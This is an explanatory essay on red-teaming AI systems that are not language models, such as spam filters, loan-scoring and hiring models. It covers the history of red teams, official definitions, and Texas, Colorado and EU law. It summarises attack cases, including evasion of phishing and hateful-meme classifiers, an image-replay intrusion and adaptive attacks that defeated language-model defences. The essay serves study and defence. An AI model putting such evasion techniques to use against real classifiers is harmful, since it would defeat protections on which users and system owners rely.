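# What Counts as Red-Teaming for AI Systems Beyond Language Models

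## What the systems are and where the term came from

Red-teaming an AI system means organising people or tools to make it fail, so that its owners learn how it can fail before someone else does. The term comes from military exercises, by way of computer security. Since late 2022, most people who write about it have had chatbots in mind. The tester types hostile requests, reads the replies and notes which are harmful. But many AI systems in daily use output a label, a number, a ranking or a movement instead of text, and it is much less clear how a red team should test them.

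The most familiar of these systems is the classifier, such as an email spam filter, which assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A detector reports whether a particular thing is present in its input, and often where, as a car's camera system does with pedestrians. A scoring model produces a number for someone else to act on, such as a lender's estimate of how likely an applicant is to default. A recommender ranks items for a particular person, such as the videos a site offers next. A robot policy turns sensor readings into movements, for example to make a warehouse arm pick parcels out of a bin. These kinds overlap, since many detectors contain a classifier and a recommender is often a scoring model plus a sorting step. All of them count as non-generative systems because none produces new text, images or sound.

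Image generators are not language models, but testers test them much as they test chatbots, by writing a prompt and judging the output. OpenAI's external red-teaming programme began with an image generator, DALL-E 2, in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

### From score to decision

Most classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and a separate rule assigns a category by comparing that score with a cut-off called the threshold. A spam filter, for example, flags messages that score at or above the threshold and sends the rest to the inbox. A person chooses the threshold and can change it without retraining the model.

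Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags, and a false negative is an item that it should have flagged and let through. ("Positive" here means only "flagged", which is confusing when the thing flagged is a tumour or a fraud.) Suppose a filter with its threshold at 0.5 handles 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
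| Spam | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The filter misses 10 of 100 spam messages, a false negative rate of 10%, and wrongly flags 45 of 900 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 5%. It classifies 945 of the 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%. However, a third of the messages in the spam folder (45 of 135) are legitimate.

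Now suppose the owner raises the threshold to 0.8, and the filter catches only 75 of the spam messages but wrongly flags only 9 legitimate ones. Accuracy rises to 96.6%, even though the number of spam messages that get through rises from 10 to 25. The change helps spammers, but it also helps users who kept losing invoices. Anyone trying to make such a system fail therefore has to say which error they want. For example, a smuggler wants false negatives, while someone who wants a rival's posts taken down wants false positives.

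### Why chatbot methods do not carry over

Many of these systems take no prompt, though a robot that accepts spoken instructions is a partial exception. A fraud model takes in a row of transaction data, so a tester who wants to fool it has to change the transaction, and only in ways a real fraudster could. This requires knowledge of the field in which the system is used. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of web pages that had slipped past a phishing classifier, a model that detects fake pages designed to steal passwords. Apruzzese's group examined 100 suspicious samples by hand and found that attackers had cropped and masked images and stretched logos. These simple tricks worked because the attackers understood what such a page has to look like to a victim.

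The output of these systems is also harder to judge than a chatbot's. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a bomb, a tester can recognise the failure by reading the reply. But a tester who sees a score of 0.31, or the label "not hateful", can't tell whether it is wrong without knowing what the answer should have been.

It is sometimes easy to tell whether a system's answer is right. Almost anyone can recognise a spam email, for example, but confirming whether a scan shows a tumour may require a biopsy. A lender finds out whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have, so it cannot tell when its model has wrongly turned someone away. For a recommender, it is doubtful that there is a single right answer. One way to handle this difficulty is to take a case whose answer is already known and change it in a way that cannot alter the answer.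 For example, a confirmed phishing page with a stretched logo is still a phishing page. This works only where people can agree on which changes leave the answer the same.

Classifiers are easier to test than generative systems in one respect, because they usually give the same result for the same input. One attempt is then enough to show whether an input fools the classifier, and anyone with access can check. Microsoft, describing its own practice in 2023, noted that traditional security testing is repeatable in the same way, whereas a generative system may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so testers have to repeat their attempts. Results can also vary when testing a robot in a real room, because the light and the position of the parcel are never quite the same twice.

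CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a workshop of testers, academics and officials to caution that some forms of red-teaming do not always apply to models other than language models, or have not yet been tried on them. Its example is the specialised models that scientists use, which discussions of red-teaming often leave out. CSET suspects that this is because safety debates centre on highly capable general-purpose models. That seems right, but it is a weak reason to leave specialised models out, since a model with a few hundred users can still do damage if those users act on its output.

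### From war games to computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red in "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union and the blue team for the United States. The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same.

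Red-teaming also acquired a looser meaning. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary case, whether or not there was an enemy to impersonate. Majumdar and colleagues consider this kind of critical thinking the original point of red-teaming, and they criticize cybersecurity, and later AI, for narrowing it to breaking existing systems. Their history is questionable, since by their own account the Prussian and Cold War players were there to play the enemy. But both meanings are in use, and the difference matters more for a loan-scoring model than for a computer network, because it may be easy to find aLoan model assumption worth challenging even when it is hard to name an attacker.

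### AI red teams before chatbots

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed red teams for AI before chatbots were the obvious target. The report, which presented the results of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, recommended that AI developers borrow good practice from computer security and gave extensive red-teaming as an example clearly worth borrowing. It used the term in its security sense, in which experts or members of an organisation plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and a blue team may respond.

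In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues picked out two areas as especially suitable for red-teaming: the use of AI in cyberattack and defence, and adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can fool or corrupt models that learn from data. In adversarial machine learning, they thought theory was well ahead of practice. Many papers had shown that such models were vulnerable, but the systematic stress-testing of real-world systems had "only just begun". The closest examples they could cite were CleverHans, an open software library for testing models against attacks, and a 2017 contest in attack and defence at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They listed spam filters, speech recognition, machine translation and search engines as AI that people already relied on.

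Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in the same year. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft write that the team at first looked mainly for ordinary security holes and for "evasion attacks against classical ML models", in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misjudges it. In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool that automates attacks on AI models. It had begun as a set of scripts that each attacked one model, and had grown into a general program for attacking many, including models that take text, images or other input. The red team regularly ran it against Microsoft's own live services. Of 28 organisations that Microsoft surveyed, 25 reported that they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. The sample was small and Microsoft was promoting its own tool when it published the figure, but the result fits what Brundage and colleagues had found three years earlier.

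Records of individual exercises are scarcer and less detailed. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes one in which Microsoft's Azure Red Team used an automated system to repeatedly alter an image until a model misclassified it. The target was a new product for running AI "at the edge", meaning on devices outside the data centre. The entry doesn't include the date of the exercise or the number of attempts or successes.

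Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022), published five months before ChatGPT's release, describes how Amanda Minnich of the Microsoft team broke into a partner company's machine learning system, starting with only one block of code. She tried to confuse the system with a single image, then with several, and finally got in by replaying a sequence of images in a loop, the way burglars in films feed old footage to a security camera. The weakness apparently lay as much in how the system took in images as in how it analyzed each one.

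Facebook also had an AI Red team, led by Cristian Canton Ferrer, according to a 2020 post by its chief technology officer about a contest that had produced more than 35,000 models for detecting deepfakes. According to his RSA Conference speaker profile, *Cristian Canton*, the team studied weaknesses that come from the use or misuse of AI, in connection with misinformation and election interference.

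Canton also co-authored *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (2020), which shows in some detail what an attack on a classifier involves. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues tested models that use a meme's picture and words together to label it as hateful or not hateful. They tried to get hateful memes passed and harmless ones flagged, and required that each altered meme keep its original meaning for human users. They considered five attackers. The strongest had a complete copy of the model. Others had only its training data, or only a publicly available component that it reused. The weakest knew nothing about machine learning and could only add noise or make other crude changes.

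Small changes to the image caused errors in 45% of cases on average, and changes to the characters of the text caused errors in 30%. Combining the two raised the error rate to 73%, though that figure is the best result rather than an average. An attacker with only the public component could still do substantial damage. The 73% is less startling because the models were right only 59% to 63% of the time on a two-way choice before the attacks. This research study used public models and a public set of memes, so whether it counts as red-teaming Facebook, or as red-teaming at all, depends on how much weight one gives to testing the live system.

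Some of these teams' work involved no attacker. The Facebook AI staff page *Caner Hazirbas* lists Hazirbas, a researcher on Facebook's team, as first author of a 2021 dataset for checking whether vision and audio models are equally accurate across ages, genders, apparent skin tones and lighting conditions. Tech Brew reported that a Google group called ProFair would test whether an image classifier performed equally well across skin tones. The group held live sessions in which several people tried to break the product at once and shared leads, and it also collected data designed to be difficult. Tech Brew called all of this red-teaming.

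Smaller security firms were using the phrase too. *Practical AI Red Teaming*, a 2021 talk at the Hack In The Box security conference, described an engagement against facial recognition software and hardware. The speakers wanted to find out whether the threats described in academic papers existed in practice.

The practice was several years old when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they came from the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. By that time Microsoft was using the term more broadly, to cover harmful content as well as security holes, and failures that ordinary users run into as well as those that attackers provoke. Between 2021 and October 2024, its red team carried out more than 80 operations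 on over 100 products, all of which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe as generative. By the time of CSET's workshop in December 2024, many people understood an AI red team to be simply a group that tries to break a generative model.

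## How official definitions and laws use the term

The official American definition was much wider than the popular idea of red-teaming. President Joe Biden set it out in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's flaws and vulnerabilities, often with the developers' help and in a controlled environment. The testers are most often dedicated red teams that "adopt adversarial methods" to find problems such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

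President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had already copied both sentences almost word for word into its *Glossary of Terms* (2024). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, still has the first sentence in its online glossary. Colorado's legislators included red teaming in a statute in 2024 and referred readers to NIST for the meaning.

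### The definition applied to a loan-scoring model

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, and rejects anyone whose estimate is above a threshold. This easily fits the order's definition of an "AI system", which is any software, hardware or data system that relies on AI even in part. The order's definition of AI includes machine-based systems that make predictions. The order defines an "AI model" separately, as one component of a larger system, so a red team can also test the threshold and the software that reads applicants' payslips. It is less clear whether the system includes the loan officer who can overrule the score, since the definition lists only technology. A points card that analysts drew up by hand probably isn't covered, because AI as the order defines it builds its models "through analysis in an automated manner".

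The order does not define "structured". Presumably the word excludes flaws found by chance, as when a clerk answering complaints notices that the model rejects everyone from one postcode. It excludes little else, since any lender that checks its model against last year's repayments according to a written plan has run a structured test.

The stated purpose, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, is more demanding. A lender might run that same check to satisfy its regulator that the model is accurate, and stop once the average looks good. A red team would keep looking for the kinds of applicant on whom the model does badly. Both could use the same data and software. The testers differ in their aim, which is difficult for an outsider to verify afterwards.

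"Vulnerability" is a security term for a weakness that someone can exploit. A loan model has one if applicants can improve their scores by moving debts to a lender that doesn't report them. The definition also covers flaws, which don't have to be exploitable, so it includes a model that misjudges people. But a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected, so its testers may strongly suspect that the model turns away good borrowers without being able to confirm any case.

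Under the order, red-teaming is "often" done in a controlled environment and with the developers' help, so neither is required. A lender can easily create a controlled environment by loading a copy of the model onto a separate machine and testing it with invented applicants, raising the income by $100 at a time. Getting the developers' help is easy if the lender built the model, but may be impossible if it buys scores from a vendor that keeps its methods secret. If an advocacy group tested a lender's public website without help, the test would still fit the definition.

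The order's reference to adversarial methods fits worst. To test for fraud, a tester can imitate an applicant who invents an employer. But a tester checking whether the model treats women worse than men has no adversary to imitate, because the women who apply are not trying to make the model fail. One could stretch "adversarial" to cover any determined search for bad results, or accept that this is red-teaming without the usual method. The order's wording allows the second reading, because it describes only what red teams do "most often".

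In a paper about how NIST should write its red-teaming guidelines, Carnegie Mellon University (2024) omitted that qualification. It paraphrased the order as defining a structured testing effort "using adversarial methods", which turns a typical feature into a required one. A lender's test for sex discrimination qualifies under the original wording but is doubtful under the paraphrase. The paper also reports a complaint from Professor Heidari, who thought many people would welcome the mention of a specific method in a landmark policy document, but that the document left open what a red-teaming exercise involves and how to run one well.

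The order's phrase "discriminatory outputs" suits a chatbot's replies better than a loan model's scores, since no number is discriminatory by itself. Whether a loan model discriminates depends on which comparison the tester makes, and the order gives no guidance on that. For example, a model might give a 62-year-old applicant a 0.31 chance of default and give the same score when the tester changes only the age to 35. The model appears fair in that comparison, but it may still turn away older applicants twice as often as younger ones because it marks down pension income, which few young people have.

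The order's list also includes undesirable behaviour and limitations, which widens the definition further. A model that works poorly for self-employed people has a limitation, for example, and ordinary quality control would find it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy commented at the time that the order used AI red-teaming as an umbrella term. It said the definition was clearly not confined to security, did not necessarily require attacks, and arguably covered bug bounties, automated scanning and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). The Center warned against conflating these, because each has its own method. Its reading of the definition is hard to fault, and it creates a problem for loan models, because a lender could describe almost any planned test as red-teaming.

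Biden's order applied the term more narrowly than its definition allowed. According to the Center, only developers of foundation models, the large general models that underlie chatbots, had to report test results to the government. The order also called for recommendations to federal agencies on "AI red-teaming for generative AI". So the definition covered loan-scoring models, but the requirements that used the term largely did not apply to them.

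### Two meanings at NIST

NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* includes only the first sentence of the order's definition, leaving out red teams, adversarial methods and discriminatory outputs. On its own, that sentence is even less specific about method than the full definition. The entry's only listed source is a set of guidelines, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). Under the order, a dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security or public health, so a loan-scoring model would not qualify.

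Booth and colleagues also say that their guidelines address only cybersecurity, and they name bias among the other risks that organisations should manage. The definition's wording covers a test for discriminatory lending, but the guidelines are about neither lending models nor discrimination. The wide reading could still be right, because a manual can define a word more broadly than its subject requires, and this one took the definition from the order. But a lender that cites NIST as authority for calling its fairness test red-teaming is relying on a cybersecurity manual.

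The guidelines list red teaming and adversarial testing as separate items, alongside penetration testing and several routine software tests. Booth and colleagues evidently saw the first two as different, but their glossary has no entry for adversarial testing.

NIST also has an older definition from computer security, which describes a *red team* as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's security. This definition excludes the advocacy group testing a lender's website, because the group has no permission, and a test for sex discrimination, because it involves no adversary and no breach of security. International standards bodies also have a document on red-teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, but neither of the state laws below refers to it by name.

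### Texas protects companies that test

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*) took effect on 1 January 2026. Texas was the second state, after Colorado, to pass an AI law with broad requirements for both businesses and public bodies, according to the Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025). The Act covers systems that produce "content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations", including those that score loans or screen job applicants.

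Only the state attorney general can enforce the main prohibitions in court. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

Section 552.105(e) protects a defendant who discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred;
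- testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing";
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

Law firms disagree about whether a company that finds a violation by testing must also comply with a framework. On the text of the Act, it need not. The drafting is clumsy, because the condition about frameworks comes before the words "an internal review process" and a hurried reader could take it for a general requirement. But it sits inside the fourth item, the word "or" separates that item from the others, and nothing connects it to testing. (A lender has little use for a profile written for generative AI, so if it did rely on internal review, it would probably turn to some other framework.)

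Because the second item covers "testing, including" the red-team kind, Texas doesn't require a company to show that its test was a red-team exercise, only that it tested the system rather than merely reviewing it. A lender that feeds invented applicants to its model is testing it, while a compliance officer who reads the documentation and sees that the model uses date of birth is reviewing it. A statistical analysis of last year's decisions could be either, and a company without a framework has a strong incentive to call it a test.

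The protection in 552.105(e) does not require a company to fix the violation. Under a separate section on cures, the attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies as needed. Read literally, 552.105(e) would let a company that discovered a violation through its own testing escape liability even if it continued the violation. The legislature is unlikely to have intended that, and relying on this reading would be risky.

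The protection also does nothing for red-teaming done before launch, because the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. It mainly helps companies that keep testing after release.

### What a red team could discover under the Texas Act

The Act's rule on discrimination limits the protection further. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against people on grounds that include race, sex, age and disability. Disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group whether or not anyone intended it, is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent.

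A red team that compares a model's inputs with its outputs can find only impact. If it reports that a lender's model rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, it has found something serious, but not yet a violation of this Act, so the protection does not apply. To come closer, the testers would need evidence beyond the outputs, such as a line of code that deducts points for age or an email in which a manager asks for that deduction.

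It is also odd to speak of a company discovering its own intention. The plausible case is a large company whose management learns through testing what one department or supplier has built into the model, and the statutory defence could be useful there.

In other cases, the finding may matter more because of how the lender responds. A lender that leaves the model running after receiving the red team's report does so knowing how it affects older applicants. The attorney general could offer that knowledge, along with the impact itself, as evidence of intent. This might not persuade a court, since foreseeing a result is different from wanting it. But the attorney general could obtain the report fairly easily, since a consumer complaint allows the office to demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and "any known limitations".

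A federally insured bank counts as complying with the discrimination rule if it complies with all state and federal banking law. This does not apply to lenders without federal insurance. The protection for testers covers only the attorney general's actions for penalties and injunctions under that section. A rejected applicant who sues under a federal discrimination law can therefore use the red team's report as evidence, and the Texas Act gives the lender no defense against that use.

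### Colorado's defence that never took effect

Colorado's first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), did not require discrimination to be intentional. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment "or impact" that results from using an AI system, and required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of it. High-risk systems included those that played a substantial part in decisions about loans, jobs, housing or insurance. An unequal result wouldn't automatically have violated the Act, but a red team that measured one would have found the kind of harm the Act addressed.

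Colorado's Act offered a defence if a company could prove two things. First, it had to have discovered and cured the violation through feedback that it had encouraged, through "adversarial testing or red teaming", or through an internal review. Second, it had to be otherwise in compliance with a risk management framework. The Act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and accepted other recognised frameworks that were at least about as strict.

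Colorado's Act was to give "adversarial testing" and "red teaming" the meanings found in NIST's definitions or usage, which left the meaning of red teaming unclear. The governor approved the Act on 17 May 2024, but NIST did not publish the guidelines by Booth and colleagues, which define the term broadly, until July. A search for discriminatory loan decisions would not have been red teaming under NIST's older security definition but probably would have been under the later one, so a court would have had to choose between the two definitions.

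The choice would hardly have mattered for a company's own staff, because their work could count as internal review anyway. It might have mattered for an outside firm hired to test the company's model. That work is not obviously internal and isn't feedback from a user or deployer, so the company would have wanted to call it red teaming.

Two other provisions affected testers. Running a high-risk system solely to find or prevent discrimination did not count as algorithmic discrimination, so a lender could test its model with invented applicants without the rejections being treated as violations. But a developer whose testing showed that a deployed system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to inform the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. A developer that tested more would have had more to report, and might reasonably have doubted that the defence was worthwhile.

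No company ever used the defence. The Act had been postponed to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the 2024 Act would not take effect.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives companies no defence for finding their own violations through red-teaming, adversarial testing or any other method. It drops the term even though it fits non-generative systems better than the old law did. It covers technology whose output includes "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores" and which materially influences an important decision about a person. It excludes spam filtering, fraud prevention and content moderation.

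One reason may be that the duties have changed. Instead of taking care to prevent discrimination, companies must notify people that they use such technology, keep records, and offer those who get a bad result a chance to correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. A company can breach these duties even if its model has no faults, and it would not need a red team to discover the breach.

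A red team's results can still have legal effects under the new law. Developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about known limitations and risks, so a developer whose testers find that a loan model does badly for older applicants probably has to disclose that. If it doesn't, it may lose the chance to cure the violation. The attorney general normally allows 60 days for this where a cure seems possible, but can refuse when the violation was knowing or repeated. The 60-day rule expires at the start of 2030. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law. A person who suffers discrimination can still sue under Colorado's existing laws, and the court will divide the fault between developer and deployer.

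The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay it.

### The European Union separates attacks from bias

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Under Article 55, companies that provide these models must carry out the testing and document it. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It doesn't use the term red-teaming, but it requires these systems to be accurate, robust, and able to withstand attempts to manipulate them, such as corrupted training data or inputs designed to cause errors.

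A European lender must therefore achieve a result but can choose how to demonstrate it. For security, this choice may make little difference, since it's hard to see how anyone could show that a model withstands attacks without trying some. It matters more for discrimination, because the attacks in Article 15 come from outsiders who interfere with a system, and the Act deals with bias mainly through its rules on training data. A lender could satisfy that part of Article 15 by thoroughly testing its model against fraudsters and still learn nothing about how the model treats older applicants.

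Article 55, which explicitly requires the makers of large general-purpose models to test them adversarially, has applied since August 2025. Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attack, was due to follow a year later, but in July 2026 the EU adopted a set of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the duties for these systems. The amendments have been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

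One of the Omnibus amendments widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps testers because comparing approval rates across ethnic groups requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law makes difficult to collect and use.

### An employer checks its screening model

Suppose an employer's model scores job applications and rejects those below a threshold. An analyst in the personnel department suspects that the model disadvantages older people and checks its last 1,000 decisions. It passed 300 of the 600 applicants under 50 (50%) but only 100 of the 400 aged 50 or over (25%). Does this analysis count as red-teaming?

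The employer has probably red-teamed its model under the wording of Biden's order. The analyst planned a test to find flaws, and the order lists discriminatory outputs as an example of a flaw. The order did not require an opponent, a dedicated team or hostile input, and the test had none of these. It would not have been red-teaming under the order if the analyst had come across the same figures while adding up recruitment costs, even though the employer would know just as much about its model. Neither case is red-teaming under NIST's older definition, because nobody imitated an attacker.

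NTIA's glossary separately defines an "AI audit" as an evaluation against transparent criteria, and NTIA reserves the term for independent evaluations. The employer examined its own system, so its check was not an audit in that sense and would not satisfy New York City's bias audit law, which requires an independent auditor for certain hiring tools. The definition of red-teaming does not require independence, so, oddly, a check can be too informal to count as an audit and still count as red-teaming.

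Suppose two colleagues then resubmit an application that the model has passed, changing only the graduation year from 2015 to 1985, and the model rejects it. They delete the year, and the model rejects it again. They then shorten the list of previous jobs, and it passes. After a few dozen more attempts, they conclude that the model penalizes long careers. Most people would more readily call this red-teaming than the analyst's table, because the testers hunted for a failure and used each result to choose the next attempt. The official definitions don't distinguish between the two, which is a serious weakness and supports Heidari's complaint.

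The distinction might matter a little in Texas. The gap between 50% and 25% is a disparate impact, which would not prove a violation by itself. If the attorney general had other evidence of intent, the employer would want to argue that it had discovered the violation through testing. The experiment with altered applications is plainly a test. The analyst's table could count as an internal review, in which case the employer would also need to show that it substantially complied with a risk framework. A dated plan written before anyone looked at the figures would help the employer argue that the table was also a test.

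In Colorado, from January 2027, neither exercise would give the employer any protection. The employer would have to tell each rejected applicant within 30 days what part the model had played in the decision. An applicant who then sued for age discrimination could ask to see the analyst's table.

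## What makes a test a red-team exercise

Official definitions don't settle whether the employer's table of pass rates was red-teaming, and practitioners would disagree about it because they have different ideas of what a red team is for. On the security account, a red team imitates a real attacker. On the broad account, it looks systematically for flaws of any kind. On the critical-thinking account, it questions the whole plan, including whether anyone should build the system.

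### Three accounts and who holds them

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) take a security view in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They call the imitation of adversaries "the defining feature of red-teaming" and treat AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming. They argue that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. A fraudster who can't fool a bank's fraud model may be able to phone customer service and persuade someone to release the payment. A team that tests only the model would miss that weakness.

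A review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams found that every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, while no cyber paper did. None of the AI papers reported planning the exercise beforehand with the system's owner or scanning the software around the model. Company teams publish little, so the real gap between the two fields may be narrower than the published papers suggest, but it probably exists.

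Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs so much from ordinary software that the security field's rules would hold back AI testers. They reply that an attacker looking for the easiest way in ignores the distinction. This answer works well for fraud and break-ins but less well for a model that misjudges pensioners, because no attacker is involved.

In October 2023, CSET made a related complaint that people were using "red-teaming" to mean prompt hacking, or writing instructions that get round a chatbot's safeguards. CSET thought prompt hacking was closer to stress testing than to breaking into a network, and pointed out that this usage leaves out AI systems that aren't language models. It wanted the definition to include attacks such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data again, but also to cover accidental harm. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024)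 reports that at DEF CON in 2024, the vast majority of conversations about AI red-teaming still assumed that the tester would be prompting a language model.

Few people explicitly defend the broad account. It is more a habit of speech, which the American definition of 2023 turned into policy. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 used "red teamers", "for simplicity", for everyone who did stress testing, boundary testing or red-teaming.

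In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises on language models and 104 research papers. (Feffer, Sinha and Heidari also worked on the paper that defends the security account.) In 20 of the papers, people did the testing by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 repeatedly altered a prompt until something went wrong, and 28 attacked a particular part of the model or its training. The six exercises differed just as much in their aims, their staff and what they disclosed. Feffer and colleagues concluded that the term might be useful as a broad label, but that offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater".

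Their count of papers probably makes the confusion look greater than it is, because they also searched for "jailbreak" and may have included work that was never presented as red-teaming. The differences among the six exercises are better evidence of it.

Majumdar and colleagues, who hold the critical-thinking account, want red teams to start before there is a system to attack. Their system-level exercises cover seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. If a lender were considering a loan-scoring model, the team would first ask whether the lender needed AI at all, and what the model must never do. Later the team might ask how applicants could game the form, who was missing from the training data, and whether anyone would notice if accuracy slipped as the economy changed. After retiring the model, the lender would still need to destroy old records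 and correct any staff who assumed that the replacement worked the same way.

Majumdar and colleagues also describe model-level exercises, which test the limits of the model itself. Their advice on these comes from interviews about language models, so people testing a classifier will find the system-level part more useful.

Some security people also hold this view. One told Singh and colleagues, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." The job was to tell the client that it needed a risk assessment. But a competent project manager would ask many of the same questions without anyone calling it red-teaming.

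### Seven candidate conditions

These accounts suggest seven conditions that an exercise might have to meet to count as red-teaming: authorisation, intent to find failure, adaptive search, open scope, a threat model, attention to the system around the model, and a route from findings to repairs. Most of them are more useful for judging the quality of a red-team exercise than for deciding whether an exercise counts as one.

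Authorisation matters most in security, where permission may be the only difference between a red team and intruders. Sinha and colleagues want the owner and testers to agree on rules of engagement beforehand. These rules set the scope and threat model, specify what the testers must not touch, and protect testers legally if they act in good faith. But many people test AI systems without asking. After ChatGPT's release, users swapped prompts that defeated its safeguards, and researchers who studied them described this as red-teaming in the wild. When a company publishes an image classifier for anyone to download, a student can break it on a laptop without needing permission. Authorisation therefore seems to be a condition for red-teaming someone else's system lawfully, not for a test to count as red-teaming.

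The intent to find failure is harder to leave out of the definition, because it separates a red team from a lender that checks its model only to satisfy a regulator. The best counterexample is a weak one. Feffer and colleagues found that some early work called red-teaming was open-ended experimentation to learn what a model could do. But testers have to learn what a system does before they can break it, so this work looks like preparation that was named after the testing that followed.

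The argument for adaptive search is that real opponents learn from their mistakes. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, cite a study of language-model defences that had stopped nearly every attack in fixed tests. Attackers who adapted to the defences got through more than 90% of the time. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* likewise describes red-teaming as typically interactive and iterative. But if a bank hires a team to break into its vault and the first door the team tries is unlocked, the team has still done its job, even though it had no failures to learn from. The requirement seems to be that the testers would have changed course if they had needed to.

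People who insist on open scope think a red team should find what nobody had thought of. The practitioner who wanted clients to have a risk assessment told Singh and colleagues that red teams are for things the client hasn't considered, and that much AI "red-teaming" is routine checking that should have happened before release. But many teams that are clearly red teams have a narrow assignment. The team at the vault has only one goal, though it can pick the lock, climb through the roof or charm a member of staff, and that freedom to choose a method may be what matters. A wide choice of goals also doesn't guarantee a wide search. Feffer and colleagues found that testers short of time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce.

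A threat model defines which attempts are fair and which results count as failures. Sinha and colleagues warn that without one, a team may spend weeks on a clever attack when a real attacker could reach the same goal more easily. Yet several of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had only a vague aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and all six still found problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a threat model. One of CSET's examples has no attacker, only members of the public who act on a chatbot's bad legal advice. If the term covers that case, almost any test plan has a threat model, and requiring one excludes very little.

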